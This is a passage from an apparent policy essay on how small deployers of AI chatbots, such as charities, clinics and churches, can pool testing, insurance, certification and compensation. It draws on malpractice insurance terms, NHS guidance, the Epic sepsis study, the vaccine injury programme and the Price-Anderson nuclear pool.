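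In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says most companies haven't bought AI policies. A charity that pays €300 a year for its chatbot is unlikely to be among the first to buy one. A platform could more realistically insure all its customers under one policy, because it can show the insurer its test results and spread the cost.

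### Cover for clinicians

Medical insurers have been more willing to cover AI, provided a clinician makes the decision. According to Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion and would defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. Other insurers were introducing special terms, some of which distinguished between approved and experimental tools.

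Dental Protection's *New position* (2025) sets out similar conditions. Dental Protection is part of the Medical Protection Society, a membership body that helps clinicians with claims at its discretion. Dental Protection assists members who use AI within their own specialty if a human makes the final decision. It excludes fully autonomous systems, data breaches, and claims arising from a tool's defects or "technical limitations".

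These terms would not cover the clinic that turned a general chatbot into a triage tool if the chatbot sorted patients without supervision. Coverage would be uncertain even if a nurse approved every decision, because when she accepts a bad recommendation, the harm comes partly from her judgement, which the terms cover, and partly from a technical limitation, which they don't.

In England, state schemes remove most of this uncertainty for the National Health Service (NHS). NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that its schemes cover negligence in NHS care involving AI, even if an employee used a tool without approval. It says claims are far more likely to be made against the treating organisation than against the developer. It therefore advises NHS organisations to agree in the contract how they can recover money from the manufacturer, and to require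 the manufacturer to hold enough insurance.

A practice with two doctors can't easily negotiate such a contract. The family doctors' scheme doesn't cover breaches of data protection law, and the medical defence bodies normally don't either, according to *Data breach incidents*, advice from SSLMCs, a body representing doctors in Surrey and Sussex.

### Pooled testing and purchasing

A charity federation could buy the deadline test that no single member can afford. With 300 members, the €20,000 test would cost each about €67, far less than the harm it prevents. The federation would also have housing lawyers who could write good test questions. But if the model changed ten times a year, the federation would need about 450 members to justify repeating the test after each change. It would therefore do well to negotiate a promise from the platform to keep the tested version in place, and it has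 more bargaining power than any single member.

Someone has to pay before there are any savings, and charities are finding that harder. The share of British charities that received grants for digital costs fell from 30% to 17% in a year, according to *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (Ballam, 2026), an interview with the survey's co-author Zoe Amar. Amar said there was no "ecosystem" to support charities' progress with AI. Ballam, who works for a digital agency, suggested that smaller charities could benefit from open-source tools and infrastructure built by larger ones. That would save development costs, but a small charity would still need someone to maintain its copy.

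Health networks offer a more developed example. NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* describes how a regional health board divides the work of introducing AI scribes:

- the board supplies a common data protection assessment, which practices can sign and adapt;
- an outside company guides each practice through the required safety process for £100, collects the hazards that practices record, and warns the others about new ones;
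- each practice updates its privacy notice, explains the scribe to patients, informs its staff and carries out regular reviews;
- each practice pays for its own scribe once any free pilot ends.

This division is sensible because when one practice reports a fault, the others can check for it. For example, a scribe could record a physical examination that never happened during a telephone call. The board has also started a pilot with 42 practices, but its guidance gives no results. The shared log can't show how often a scribe makes mistakes, because it includes only those that doctors notice and record.

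Churches already pool some of their purchasing. The Insurance Board arranges insurance for churches in several American denominations, and its *Cybersecurity & AI* (2026) advises them to restrict what information AI tools can access and to keep a human review step. A denomination could also test a church chatbot's answers on doctrine once for all its congregations. This testing would require theologians more than engineers. Independent churches would have to rely on the platform or on each other.

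### Assurance bodies and local conditions

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that organisations set up AI governance, monitor their tools, assess them for bias and report incidents confidentially. The two bodies planned to follow this with practical handbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance can save a clinic the work of deciding what to check, but the clinic still has to do the checks and pay for them.

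Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, publishes its testing methods for others to adapt. Its head of AI, Yang, says in *Will AI rules leave small hospitals behind?* (2025) that small hospitals need technical and financial help as well as guidance. He is right that a published method isn't enough, because a small clinic still has too few cases to test for bias.

In 2024 the Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of independent laboratories that would test tools on data from many hospitals, which would be more useful to such a clinic. A laboratory could gather the missing cases, and the developer could pay for the test. But a developer that chooses and pays its own tester may look for a lenient one, and some of the coalition's members sell the tools that the laboratories would examine. There is still little evidence that the guidance or the laboratories have made patients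 safer.

Even a good test of a tool at one hospital can fail to predict how well it will work at another. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a study of a widely used sepsis warning from the health records company Epic. On a standard scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan the warning scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A small hospital that relied on Epic's scores would have expected a much better tool than Michigan found.

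Shared testing can allow for this if the laboratory reports separate results for different kinds of hospitals and patients. The small hospital can then look up the results for hospitals like itself. It can also do a few local checks that need little expertise, such as confirming that the tool receives the right blood tests in the right units.

### Certificates and the people who give them

A certified tool is the easiest form of shared help to use, because the deployer only has to check that the certificate covers the product and its intended purpose. In June 2025 NHS England told practices to use only AI scribes that met its standards. According to SSLMCs, a scribe that summarises consultations must have at least Class 1 medical device status. But manufacturers of most Class 1 devices assess their own compliance, so the status is not proof of independent testing.

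Outside certification can also create false confidence. The French company PIP sold breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. PIP hid the silicone from inspectors. It went bankrupt in 2010, and many of the women sought compensation from the certifier. German courts rejected their claims, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

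Another problem with AI certificates is that the product changes. A certificate is reliable only if it names a version and lapses when the supplier makes a material change. Even then, the deployer may be unable to confirm which version it is using.

Smaller advisers also risk being sued. If a federation tells its members that a chatbot is safe for eviction questions, it may be liable under *Hedley Byrne* if that advice was careless, and its own professional insurance may exclude AI. It would do better to publish exactly what it tested, such as 300 questions about deadlines on one dated version, and how many answers were wrong, than to add so many disclaimers that the advice becomes useless.

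### Public advice services

Public services can spread the cost of advice over all taxpayers. The European Commission runs a service desk for questions about the EU AI Act, and publicly funded digital innovation hubs across Europe help smaller organisations try out technology before they buy it. The charity could save a lawyer's fee by asking the desk whether its chatbot is high-risk, but the desk doesn't test the chatbot or check the eviction deadline.

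An American programme for small medical practices is an encouraging precedent. From 2010 the federal government funded about 60 regional centres to help these practices choose and set up electronic records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that clinicians who signed up were about twice as likely as others to earn a federal payment for using such records. Keener clinicians probably signed up more often, which would explain part of the difference, and the finding concerns adoption rather than safety. But it suggests that practices without technical staff will use hands-on help if it is local and mostly paid for by someone else.

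### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay people when the responsible party has no money or nobody can prove who was at fault. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests the American vaccine injury programme and the American insurance pool for nuclear power as models for AI.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines. An excise tax funds the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. People injured by a covered vaccine must file a claim with the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme normally pays the claimant's reasonable legal fees, even if the claim fails,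 as long as it was made in good faith.

By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion. It had compensated about 12,000 claims and dismissed slightly more. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't accept that the vaccine caused the injury, according to Hilbert. The programme therefore helps many people who might have lost in court.

However, it has often been slow. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, partly because thousands of people alleged that vaccines had caused autism. A separate federal fund for COVID-19 vaccines has a much worse record. It pays no legal fees and usually gives people only a year to claim, and by 2025 it had paid fewer than 100 of more than 13,000 COVID-related claims. How much a fund helps people therefore depends heavily on its deadlines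 and the proof it requires.

A fund for chatbot advice could have a similar list. If a transcript shows that the chatbot gave the tenant the wrong legal deadline, and she missed the correct one, the fund could presume that the error caused her loss. She wouldn't have to find out what had gone wrong inside the chatbot. If the platform has kept the transcript, proof would in one respect be easier than with vaccines, because the transcript records the mistake.

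The main drawback is that a flat charge doesn't reward care. If every platform paid the same levy, one that skipped the deadline test would save money and leave the others to share the cost of the additional claims. The vaccine tax has the same weakness, but a regulator examines vaccines before anyone can sell them, and nobody does that for a housing chatbot. Platforms would therefore need a separate duty to test, and the fund would need the power to recover its payments from those that ignored it.

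### Compulsory insurance for suppliers

If insurance is compulsory, insurers can charge careless suppliers more. Compulsory insurance also ensures that a platform with few assets can pay for the harm it causes, up to the limit of the policy. The charity would need no technical skill to check the platform's insurance certificate before subscribing.

The nuclear scheme shows how suppliers can insure against a loss too large for any one of them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires each operator of a large American reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers quickly paid the living expenses of families who had left the area, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The shared pool has never been used,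 so how well it would work in a disaster is unknown.

A similar pool would suit model developers better than small platforms. There are few leading developers, they have large revenues, and one faulty update from any of them could affect thousands of organisations. Having to pay for each other's failures would give them a reason to press for better testing. The government can enforce the nuclear rules by refusing a licence, but it would find rules for small platforms harder to enforce because anyone with a website can start selling a chatbot builder.

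Compulsory insurance also lets insurers decide who may trade. If they all refused to cover housing advice, a platform would have to stop offering it, even if its chatbot did more good than harm. A legislature could avoid this by starting with a modest minimum, such as €1 million per platform, and having the state cover part of the largest losses. If each tenant were owed €30,000, that minimum would compensate 33 in full, which is enough for most ordinary faults but not for the update that misleads 400.
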